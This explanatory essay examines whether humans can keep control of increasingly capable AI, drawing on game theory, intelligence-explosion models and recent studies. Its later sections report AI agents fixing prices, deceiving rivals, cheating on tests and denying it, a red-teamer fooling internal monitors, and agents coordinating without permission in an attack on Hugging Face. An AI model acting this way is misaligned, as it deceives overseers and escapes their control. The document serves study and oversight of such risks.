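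Hanson doubts that one AI project could outrun all the others. In a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law To Values*, he argued for relying on law, and compared planning for a future with far more capable machines to choosing a country to retire to. A retiree with few skills to offer needs the locals to obey laws that protect his savings, but does not need them to share his tastes or religion. Hanson thinks people should similarly care more about whether the machines obey the law than about their values.

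He expects machines to have their own reasons to do so. Many machines with different goals would need property law to trade and keep the peace. If the same law protected people, a machine that robbed people would threaten a system all the other machines relied on. Similarly, younger workers today could take pensioners' savings by force, but that would endanger everyone's savings, including their own.

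People could become very rich in such a world while steadily losing influence. Suppose they start out owning everything, reinvest all their income, and lose a fixed share *c* of their returns to machines that take fees or keep some of the profits. When the economy has grown by a factor of *G*, people own a fraction *G*<sup>−*c*</sup> of it. After thousandfold growth the result is:

| Share of returns that machines keep | People's share of all wealth | People's wealth compared with the start |
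|---|---|---|
| 5% | 71% | 708 times |
| 10% | 50% | 501 times |
| 30% | 13% | 126 times |

The speed of growth doesn't affect the final shares, so an intelligence explosion would just bring them about sooner. Kulveit and colleagues would call this relative disempowerment, and many people might accept it if the law continued to protect what they had.

### Why give machines rights?

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that people should give capable AI systems some legal rights in order to protect humans. They want these systems to be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. Their argument does not depend on whether AI systems have feelings.

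They first consider a case in which people and a misaligned AI system have no enforceable agreements with each other. People can leave the system alone, or attack it by shutting it down or retraining it to have different goals. The system can leave people alone or try to disempower them. Each pair of numbers in the table below gives the result for people first, then the result for the AI. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

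| | AI leaves people alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People leave AI alone** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **People attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI leaves people alone, people get a payoff of 4 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If the AI attacks, they get 1 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. Attacking is better for them either way, and the same is true for the AI. So both attack and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

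Ordinary contracts can help because each one is small enough for a court to enforce. An AI could design a turbine part in return for a month of computing power, and if either side failed to deliver, a court could order that side to pay. AIs would also need property rights, since an AI would have no reason to work for payment that its owner could take away. A promise of peace would not solve the problem, because no court could punish a side that had already destroyed the other. A right against cruel treatment would help little, because it would not increase what either side gains from peace.

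Over many years, such trades could be worth far more than a single victory. Suppose they add 3 to each side's result as long as there is peace:

| | AI trades | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People trade** | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| **People attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI trades, people now get 6 by trading and only 4 by attacking. The AI's payoffs are the same, so neither side gains by attacking if it expects the other to trade. But a side that expects an attack still does better to attack, which gets it 1 instead of 0. Contracts therefore make peace possible but don't guarantee it. With these numbers, each side should trade if it thinks the other is more than one-third likely to trade.

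Good security would also help. If strong defences meant the AI gained 2 rather than 4 from a surprise attack, it would do better to leave peaceful people alone, even without trade. The methods Kapoor and Narayanan recommend could therefore support a legal settlement.

### Who would enforce the settlement?

Narayanan says that AI systems owning companies and hiring and firing people would already be a catastrophe for human dignity and democratic government, even if the systems were aligned. Giving AI systems rights to own property and make contracts would make such companies legal, which could speed up the displacement those rights were meant to make safe. Gans instead sees safety in forbidding AI systems to own property. In his model, powerless machines might accept the ban because they would lose more than they gained by getting around it. Salib and Goldstein could answer that a misaligned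 machine is more dangerous if it has no property to lose.

An intelligence explosion makes their bargain harder to keep. If the AI became strong enough that a successful attack was worth 7 to it instead of 4, it would do better to attack than to keep trading for 6. Trade might also become less valuable to the AI as it learned to do people's work itself. People could foresee this and attack while they were still strong, and the AI could foresee that they would. The political scientist James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that a rising power cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength, so a declining one may prefer to fight early. Salib and Goldstein's contracts are therefore most useful when power is changing slowly.

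Hanson's argument has a different problem, because people can protect property among themselves while taking it from outsiders. By the late 1820s the Cherokee had treaties with the United States, a written constitution and their own courts. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia gave the land to its white citizens by lottery anyway, and the federal government drove most of the Cherokee out in 1838. The lottery did not make white Georgians afraid for their own farms, because they knew the state was taking Cherokee land.

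Machines could draw a similar line between their own property and people's. They would be less likely to do so if many of them had invested alongside people in the same companies, or feared that other machines would exclude them next. But people would then depend on machines to defend their property, and would have no remedy if the machines changed their minds. A remedy would require courts that people could rely on and some means of enforcing the judgments, so people would have to keep a good deal of effective control.

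## Can people keep directing AI research as machines do more of it?

People's control over an automated economy would depend partly on their control over the few companies that build its machines. The takeover account requires researchers to lose that control, while the concentration account and Kapoor and Narayanan's view require somebody to keep it. The displacement account could hold either way.

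Speeding up research makes it harder to direct, as the purchasing manager found when her orders multiplied, but people can still keep control of where it goes. A team can work ten times as fast and still pursue the goal its manager chose. It can also drift towards a goal nobody chose without speeding up at all.

### When each improvement speeds up the next

Automated research would speed up if what Chan and colleagues call the returns to research effort, or *r*, were above 1, and slow down if it were below 1. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input, or all the research done so far. It has the same role as *k* in Fermi's uranium pile, where the chain reaction grows if *k* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

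Suppose that machines do all the research, the hardware stays the same, and *r* is 1.5. Doubling software efficiency then requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2<sup>1/1.5</sup>, or about 1.59, so each doubling takes about 1.59 times as much new research as the one before. But each doubling also lets the same hardware run twice as many automated researchers, so the next one takes only about 79% as long.

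If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much research as the one before. Twice the workforce then needs 35% longer to do it, and progress slows down. In general, each doubling takes 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup> times as long as the last. If the first takes six months, the next four go as follows:

| Doubling | Months if *r* = 1.5 | Months if *r* = 1 | Months if *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6 | 6.0 |
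| 2 | 4.8 | 6 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 6 | 10.9 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 6 | 14.6 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 6 | 19.7 |
| Total | 20 | 30 | 59 |

The software becomes 32 times as efficient in all three cases, but this takes almost three times as long if *r* is 0.7 as if *r* is 1.5. The gap then keeps growing. If *r* is 1.5, progress is ten times as fast after a little over two years as it was at the start.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* in 2025 from the history of three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9, which favours an explosion. But the 90% intervals are wide, at 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and two of the three include values at which progress would fade. At the lowest value, 0.38, each doubling would take three times as long as the last.

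Chan and colleagues used the averages of these estimates to calculate their tenfold speedup within about a year and a half. These averages imply that twice as many researchers working at the same time get 2.6 times as much done, which is surprising because they also warn that extra researchers may duplicate each other's efforts. If twice as many researchers got exactly twice as much done, and *r* stayed the same, the tenfold speedup would take nearly two years. The conclusion still holds, but the later date shows how much the timing depends on numbers that nobody has measured well.

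Estimates of *r* from historical data could be too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who had published papers. They also studied years when companies were buying far more computing power, so some of the progress they credited to research may have come from the hardware, which would make their *r* too high. But most estimates could be too low because they leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training. They also treat a more capable system as merely more researchers, though one brilliant researcher may do what no number of mediocre ones could.

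### How long each round takes

In the example with *r* at 1.5, if the doublings kept getting shorter at the same rate, an infinite number of them would be over by the thirtieth month, which is absurd. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that models like this leave out the generation time, which is the time it takes to get from one AI system to an improved one that can start work on the next.

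Real improvements arrive in steps, whereas the usual equations treat improvement as continuous, with every gain helping at once. Suppose a system's ability starts at 10, and each step takes three months and squares it. After a year, it has reached 10 quadrillion. This is far faster than exponential growth, but ability is still finite at every date because only four steps fit into a year.

Ord shows that growth can become infinite by a particular date only if the time each improvement takes shrinks towards zero fast enough. In an example he takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, machines that design computers double their speed in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and so on, so their speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that these steps could become arbitrarily short, and he expects a period of faster-than-exponential growth to end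 when they stop shrinking.

Ord acknowledges that few people who use these models believe in infinite growth. The generation time matters more for control, because the end of each generation is a natural point for people to intervene. A company that needs three months to train a model can examine it before letting it help build the next one. If research went ten times as fast as it does today, each new model would represent two and a half years of progress at today's pace. People could examine models just as often, but each new one would be much less familiar. Ord warns that larger jumps could deprive society of the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems.

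Some steps are also much shorter than others. An AI system can adjust its own weights, the numbers set during training, or improve the software that surrounds the model and connects it to its tools. Chan and colleagues mention repeatedly improving an existing model as a possible way to avoid long training runs. A company that did this would see gains sooner, but its staff would lose the three-month wait that had given them time to think.

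### Chips, data and stubborn tasks

A company with a million automated researchers would still have to divide its chips among their experiments. The crucial uncertainty is whether useful experiments have to get bigger as the largest models do. If they do, the limited data available suggest that better software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion, according to Chan and colleagues.

More efficient software may not solve this problem, because it reduces the computation a given experiment needs but also makes the largest training runs more powerful by the same proportion. If a useful experiment always needs 1% as much computation as the largest training run, the computing power for that training run is enough for 100 experiments, however good the software gets. Automated researchers would then spend most of their time waiting for chips.

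Experiments may not have to grow. AI researchers already use very small training runs to predict the results of much larger ones, and better research might improve those predictions. But some methods may work only at a large scale, so small tests could miss them.

Data may limit AI research less than it limits other fields. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even the present pace of progress after 2028. But in mathematics and programming, models now learn from their own successful attempts at problems. Much of AI research suits this method, because an agent can change some code and quickly measure whether the result is faster, whereas a biologist may have to wait for cells to grow.

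Tasks that machines can't do would also slow AI research, as in the project where people did the last tenth of the work. Chan and colleagues cite a July 2026 model by Tom Davidson and others in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes such bottlenecks in principle. Nobody has good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate, so we can't tell from the model whether this would happen in practice.

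The historical estimates of *r* can't settle the matter either, because they come from a period when people did the research and the stock of chips grew quickly. In a software explosion, machines would do the research with roughly the chips they already had.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

More direct evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. It studied Anthropic from the inside between 12 August and 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

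METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times the old one. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the METR team was not unanimous.

Most of the evidence that outsiders can see comes from a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. The scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. METR got only 1.4 when it included models from every developer. The figure for Anthropic's models may be higher because their earlier scores were too low, or because they are less tuned to the tests than competitors' models.

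METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but said that other factors had probably influenced the initial speedup in late 2025. The pace doubled, and if the contributions simply add up, it would have risen by about 20% without AI. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

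METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions, entirely on its own, to the most important parts of training a model. Researchers described "signs of life" that it might soon do so.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. This reason is plausible, since a safety-minded company might well want to keep such information from its rivals. But the redactions leave the people who are supposed to oversee the company knowing much less than it does.

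*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that finding, but points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. The redactions affect exactly the points on which *r* depends.

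Brinsa describes another gap between what Anthropic knew and what it published. In the report it published in August, Anthropic put the speedup from AI at less than double. The private version added that the company might plausibly have passed that level, and METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its main indicators. The difference is small, but a doubling is the threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's own safety policy.

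Midway through the study, Anthropic also dropped METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing power between making its models more capable and making them safer. The check would have revealed more about the direction of research than any measure of speed, because it would have shown what the company was using its faster research for.

### Why staff feel faster than the company

In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said its best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Staff could be working twelve times faster while the company improves its models only twice as fast.

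Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, explains why. A model's capability depends on both its training computation and the quality of the software. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress. If computation keeps growing at its old pace, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Improving software takes researchers' work, but it also takes chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that work and experiments matter equally, in which case work has to speed up ninefold to make software progress three times as fast.

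Under a range of assumptions, she gets a figure between four and nine. She then raises her estimate to about ten, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. At that rate, it is as if every researcher lived through ten days for each calendar day.

Her figure is close to the one from the polls, but both are rough, and she calls hers very uncertain. METR (2026) had warned in May that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic report provided little evidence about risk, partly because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that AI made them four times as productive, but Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post on the Redwood Research blog, suggests a stricter test, which is whether Anthropic would be just as happy to lose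 all its AI assistance if its technical staff could work four hours for every hour that passed. The writer thought it very unlikely that AI had reached that level.

The amount of code engineers add is another rough check. Anthropic's engineers were adding eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, calculated that if each line is as useful as before, this implies that a researcher's output has more than doubled. Some of his colleagues disagree.

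People could still be directing AI research even if machines sped it up tenfold. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more. Once a researcher can run almost all of her experiments, her main way of directing the work shifts from choosing which ones to run to deciding which results to believe. That decision is still important, but she makes it after the machines have done the work, and she has many more results to judge.

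### Who chooses the next step

Chan and colleagues report that in August 2026, AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development by itself with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% just five months earlier. People still did or closely supervised most of the work. This measure is more useful for judging who directed the work than the share of new code written by Claude, which was already more than 80% by May.

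Claude is strongest when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system, while still passing the same checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3x speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026.

In a study from the same month, Claude agents had more freedom. They worked on an AI safety problem: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People face a version of this problem if they have to supervise machines more capable than they are. Each method was scored by how much of the gap it closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If those were 60% and 80%, a method that brought the strong model to 70% would have closed half the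 gap.

Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a total of 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing power, or $22.50 an hour. The agents proposed the ideas, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other.

This is impressive, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' result also did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. As Christiano's warning about easily scored goals would suggest, the agents did extremely well on the score but less well on what it was meant to measure, and someone had to notice the difference. As long as people decide what counts as success and check whether the score still measures it, they still direct much of the research.

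Anthropic has also tested whether Claude could choose the next step in research. The company found 129 moments in real research sessions from early 2026 when the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It gave several Claude models the work up to each moment and had them propose a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the human's choice or the model's was better. Choices by Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, were judged better than the human's 51% of the time, and those by Mythos Preview 64% of the time.

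Anthropic cautions that this comparison is unfair to the researcher, because it deliberately picked moments when the researcher could have done better. Suppose a researcher chooses well 80% of the time and a model does so 64% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If someone looks only at the researcher's mistakes, the model will still choose well in 64% of those cases, so it will seem better even though the researcher chooses well more often overall. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, because all the models faced the same moments. It suggests that Claude's judgement is improving, but not that it is better than the researchers'.

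A natural objection to all of these results is that choosing problems matters most, so machines that only carry out experiments can't drive research by themselves. Anthropic replies that great ideas are rare in AI and that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, research could become very fast even if Claude never learned to choose problems well. People would then spend most of their time directing research, and each of them would have far more of it to direct.

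In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to build an AI system that could do the work of a research intern by September 2026 and a true automated researcher by March 2028. Chan and colleagues quote the company as saying that it uses AI in "practically all parts" of its operations, including agents that help to train, test and secure future models. But GPT-6 still failed some debugging tasks, drawn from OpenAI's own research, that experienced people could complete in hours or days. A company that relies on such a system still needs people who can find the faults it misses.

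### What researchers expect

In August and September 2025, Severin Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers about automating their own work. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had previously. Nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports that 20 of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

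The interviews are better for understanding researchers' reasons than for measuring how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and one in seven agreed. They found ten of the 25 interviewees through recommendations and professional contacts, including some from a training programme for AI safety researchers. People who already worried about the subject may have been more willing to talk about it.

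Most participants expected AI to progress from a tool to a collaborator and then to an independent researcher, but they disagreed about how hard the last step would be. Those at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path through small improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Only two people clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself, although technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 of the interviews. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five.

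Fifteen participants also distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought that producing ideas would be easy but telling good ones from bad would be hard. Anthropic's figures from the following year fit the distinction between ideas and execution fairly well, since Claude improved fastest at carrying out experiments and remained weaker at choosing goals.

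Each group may have been biased. Company researchers had watched earlier predictions of obstacles fail and had seen evidence that outsiders had not, but people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, which also have investors to impress. Academics said that their culture rewards criticism and that talking about an intelligence explosion could make them look like cranks. Since then, AI systems have improved quickly at long tasks. One company researcher suggested watching for systems that could complete tasks that take people 40 hours, and thought this might be five doublings away. By June 2026, Anthropic had reported that METR measured a task length of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview.

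Some participants expected the public to see less of this research as it became more powerful. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half thought companies would keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected public release. A model that speeds up research may be worth more to its owner than the fees customers would pay for it, and selling it would help competitors. But companies also need revenue to satisfy their investors. Release dates can mislead because an unreleased model can already be helping to build its successor, so METR's study recorded when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees.

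One professor expected people to become the bottleneck once machines could complete whole research projects, and predicted that "the companies will try to remove the humans". Companies would face the same pressure as the firm that kept its human approvals, because a competitor that left fewer decisions to people would get results sooner.

### Noticing mistakes and stopping

In 2026 people at Anthropic still chose the research problems, set the tests and decided which models to train, so the speedup that METR measured does not by itself show that people have stopped directing AI research. But effective control also requires them to notice when the research goes wrong and to stop it without unacceptable losses, and measures of output are weak evidence that they can do either.

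Anthropic reports that its staff correct or take over from Claude less and less often. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Much of this must be real improvement, given how well the same models did on tests with fixed answers. But another Claude model grades each session, and it counts a session as a success only if the agent clearly did the task without needing corrections. The success rate could therefore also rise if staff became less attentive and stopped correcting some mistakes. Anthropic could tell the difference by having people closely examine a random sample of the finished work.

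Undetected mistakes matter more in AI research than in most work because later systems can inherit them. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could "poison" the development of its successors. If people read only a small part of the code and a model related to the one that wrote it checks the rest, both models might miss the same fault.

People may also lose the skills they need to check the work. Anthropic expects its staff to stop writing code and only review it once Claude's code is as good as theirs, but its engineers learned to review code by writing a lot of it. One employee had not written any for about five months. Another described days when everything broke and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are only two people's impressions, but they describe the loss of effective control more directly than any of the figures on speed.

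AI companies still seem able to pause their use of AI in research. If Anthropic's research runs at twice its old pace and would run at 1.2 times the old pace without AI, then giving up AI assistance for three months would set it back by 2.4 months of progress at the old pace. A company could survive that, even with a rival close behind. If AI raised the pace to ten times the old one, the same three months would set the company back by more than two years. The actual setback would be larger in both cases, because engineers who haven't written code for months would need time to regain their old speed.

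## Do AI agents exploit weak points in markets and organisations?

A company can pause or correct its research agents only if it knows what they are doing. In the takeover account, the company may not know, because a system with its own aims exploits any gaps it finds in the rules and safeguards around it. Researchers have watched AI systems set prices, run businesses, take tests in which shortcuts were available but forbidden, and work inside the companies that build them. Many of these systems exploited gaps, a few on a large scale. It is harder to establish whether they were trying to finish a job or to gain power.

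### Pricing programs that learned not to compete

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports a controlled experiment with much simpler software than today's. Two learning programs set prices for rival firms in a simulated market. They started with no information about the market, couldn't send each other messages, and learned by trial and error which prices earned the most. Over many repetitions, they settled on prices well above the competitive level. They typically captured 70% to 90% of the extra profit the two firms could have made by acting as a single monopoly.

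The programs kept prices high by punishing price cuts. When the researchers forced one program to undercut its rival, the rival cut its price too, and both prices then climbed back to the old level. Suppose each firm earns $10 a round at the high price. A firm that undercuts its rival earns $15 in that round, but a price war then holds it to $4 in each of the next three. It earns $27 over the four rounds, compared with $40 if it had left its price alone.

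Nobody had told the programs to collude, and they had no aim beyond profit. The experiment therefore shows that software can find a weak point in a market without wanting power or understanding what a market is. It also exposes a gap in competition law, which mostly depends on finding an agreement between firms. But the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn to collude, in a market that hardly changed, and few real firms would wait that long.

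Language models are much quicker because their training already includes some information about pricing. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer gave a similar task to GPT-4 agents, which reached high prices within a few hundred rounds. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the agents' instructions affected how high prices went. A manager could unknowingly write instructions that lead pricing agents to act as a cartel.

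### Vending machines, a café and fifteen start-ups

The company Andon Labs tests AI agents by putting them in charge of businesses, a much broader job than setting a price. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, dealing with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The model's score is the money in the bank at the end, averaged over five runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads with about $15,500, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with about $11,200. Epoch AI's description of the test, also titled *Vending-Bench 2*, gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000, about four times the leading score.

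Another version of the test, described in Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), had Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing machines and let them email each other under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 came first. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, it also invented bids from suppliers, broke agreements with its rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

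An earlier model, Claude Fable 5, went further. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. (With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 43% to 95%.) In one vending run, it planned to make a competitor depend on it for wholesale stock so that it could dictate his prices. This is close to the takeover account's prediction that a system would gain power over others through ordinary trade.

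But the designers had asked for something close to this behaviour. TechRepublic describes each model's mission as making more money than the others. A set of notes on Anthropic's published safety tests, *Andon Labs*, adds that the instructions in an earlier contest threatened to shut down the less profitable agents. A model that corners a rival under those instructions has few scruples about how it wins, but its behaviour doesn't show that it would seek the same power if nobody had told it to win.

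An agent's scruples may also reduce its profits. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found that Claude Opus 4.8 formed cartels less often than its predecessors and showed none of their deceptive or power-seeking behaviour, but earned much less. A firm that chose its agent by profit alone would have picked one of its predecessors, much as customers in the two-firm example left the firm that paid for human approval. But part of the shortfall arose because Opus 4.8 also sent money to fraudulent suppliers, so an honest agent that recognised fraud might do well.

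Agents have so far been bad at running real businesses. By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven real vending machines in the offices of AI and related firms, and agents made all the business decisions (Andon Labs, *Safety Report August 2025*, 2025). These trials grew out of the same work as Project Vend, in which Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its office. Reporters from the *Wall Street Journal* found a weak point in the agent running one AI-powered machine and manipulated it into giving away its entire stock (Slashdot, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*, 2026).

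*Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a café in Stockholm that an agent called Mona ran with a budget of $21,000. Mona arranged the electricity, advertised for staff and got a permit for outdoor seating. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. After about a month the café had sold $5,700 worth of food and drink and spent more than $16,000. An Andon Labs employee thought Mona forgot old orders once they dropped out of its working memory.

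The newest trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, gave agents even more freedom. Models think up businesses and try to make a profit from real customers. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 and a bank account for each business and no human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all fifteen lost money in the time they ran. Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89, though it sold nothing. A business that printed funeral programmes on the day of the order made two sales and lost $503.

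Three days is too short to judge a new business, and many human founders would have lost money too. Still, the results count against takeover scenarios in which a system soon makes a fortune on the open market. They are less relevant to an agent inside an AI company, which can use the company's computers without earning money.

### How often agents cheat

An agent does not need business sense to break a rule. Reward hacking is the practice of satisfying a test or a scoring system without doing the job it is supposed to measure. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which a security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents do this on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios and keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them. The models varied enormously:

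| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan counts some acts as cheating that people might call carelessness. For example, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent asked to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

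Astra is among the most capable models in the world and cheated least, so cheating does not simply rise with ability. That is good news, but even a low rate can mean a lot of cheating. If the purchasing manager's agent cheated on 0.8% of its 10,000 daily orders, that would be 80 a day. The true number might be lower, since ordinary orders offer less incentive to cheat than test scenarios, or higher if models behave better when a scenario looks like a test.

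Older models did worse on a test with explicit rules. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. AISI gave each model 475 runs at its hacking exercises, where cheating meant going outside the task's limits or using a banned shortcut. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* lists rates of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. When AISI asked afterwards, most of the models did not admit to cheating.

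Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating overall but does not eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. A stern warning with a list of banned behaviour cut the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more after at least one of the warnings. The cheating methods also changed, with fewer models looking up answers online and more probing the system that ran the test. A rule against one shortcut may therefore push an agent towards a more worrying one.

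Agents that work together can also learn from each other to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing a teammate's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated.

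The cheating carried over to new work. On a problem with no record of earlier submissions, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had not. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Because Vaid changed only what the agents saw, these results are better evidence of cause than any survey of incidents. They also mean that adding up the cheating rates of single agents can badly underestimate how much a large team will cheat.

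### Could agents run without permission?

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether the agents that AI companies use internally could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored these models. METR divided the question into means, motive and opportunity.

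The agents had some of the skills needed to exploit weak points in markets and organisations. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that they could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

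To test whether a disloyal model would have the opportunity to act, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic and acted as one. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have raised the alarm almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Current models do their hard reasoning in writing, so a company that reads it has a considerable advantage over them.

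METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months. The conclusion was an expert judgement about what agents could have done in one month of early 2026. The companies had some influence over what METR published, because each could withdraw without anyone knowing and could remove confidential details. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly support and that had little to do with its conclusions.

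### The July attack on Hugging Face

Less than four months after METR's assessment period ended, agents at OpenAI organised themselves without permission. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from about 1,300 transcripts and a large store of messages between the agents.

OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on a test of hacking skill, and each was supposed to work alone. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of its targets cannot be broken into by the route the rules require. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents eventually sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, over which California later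 sued OpenAI.

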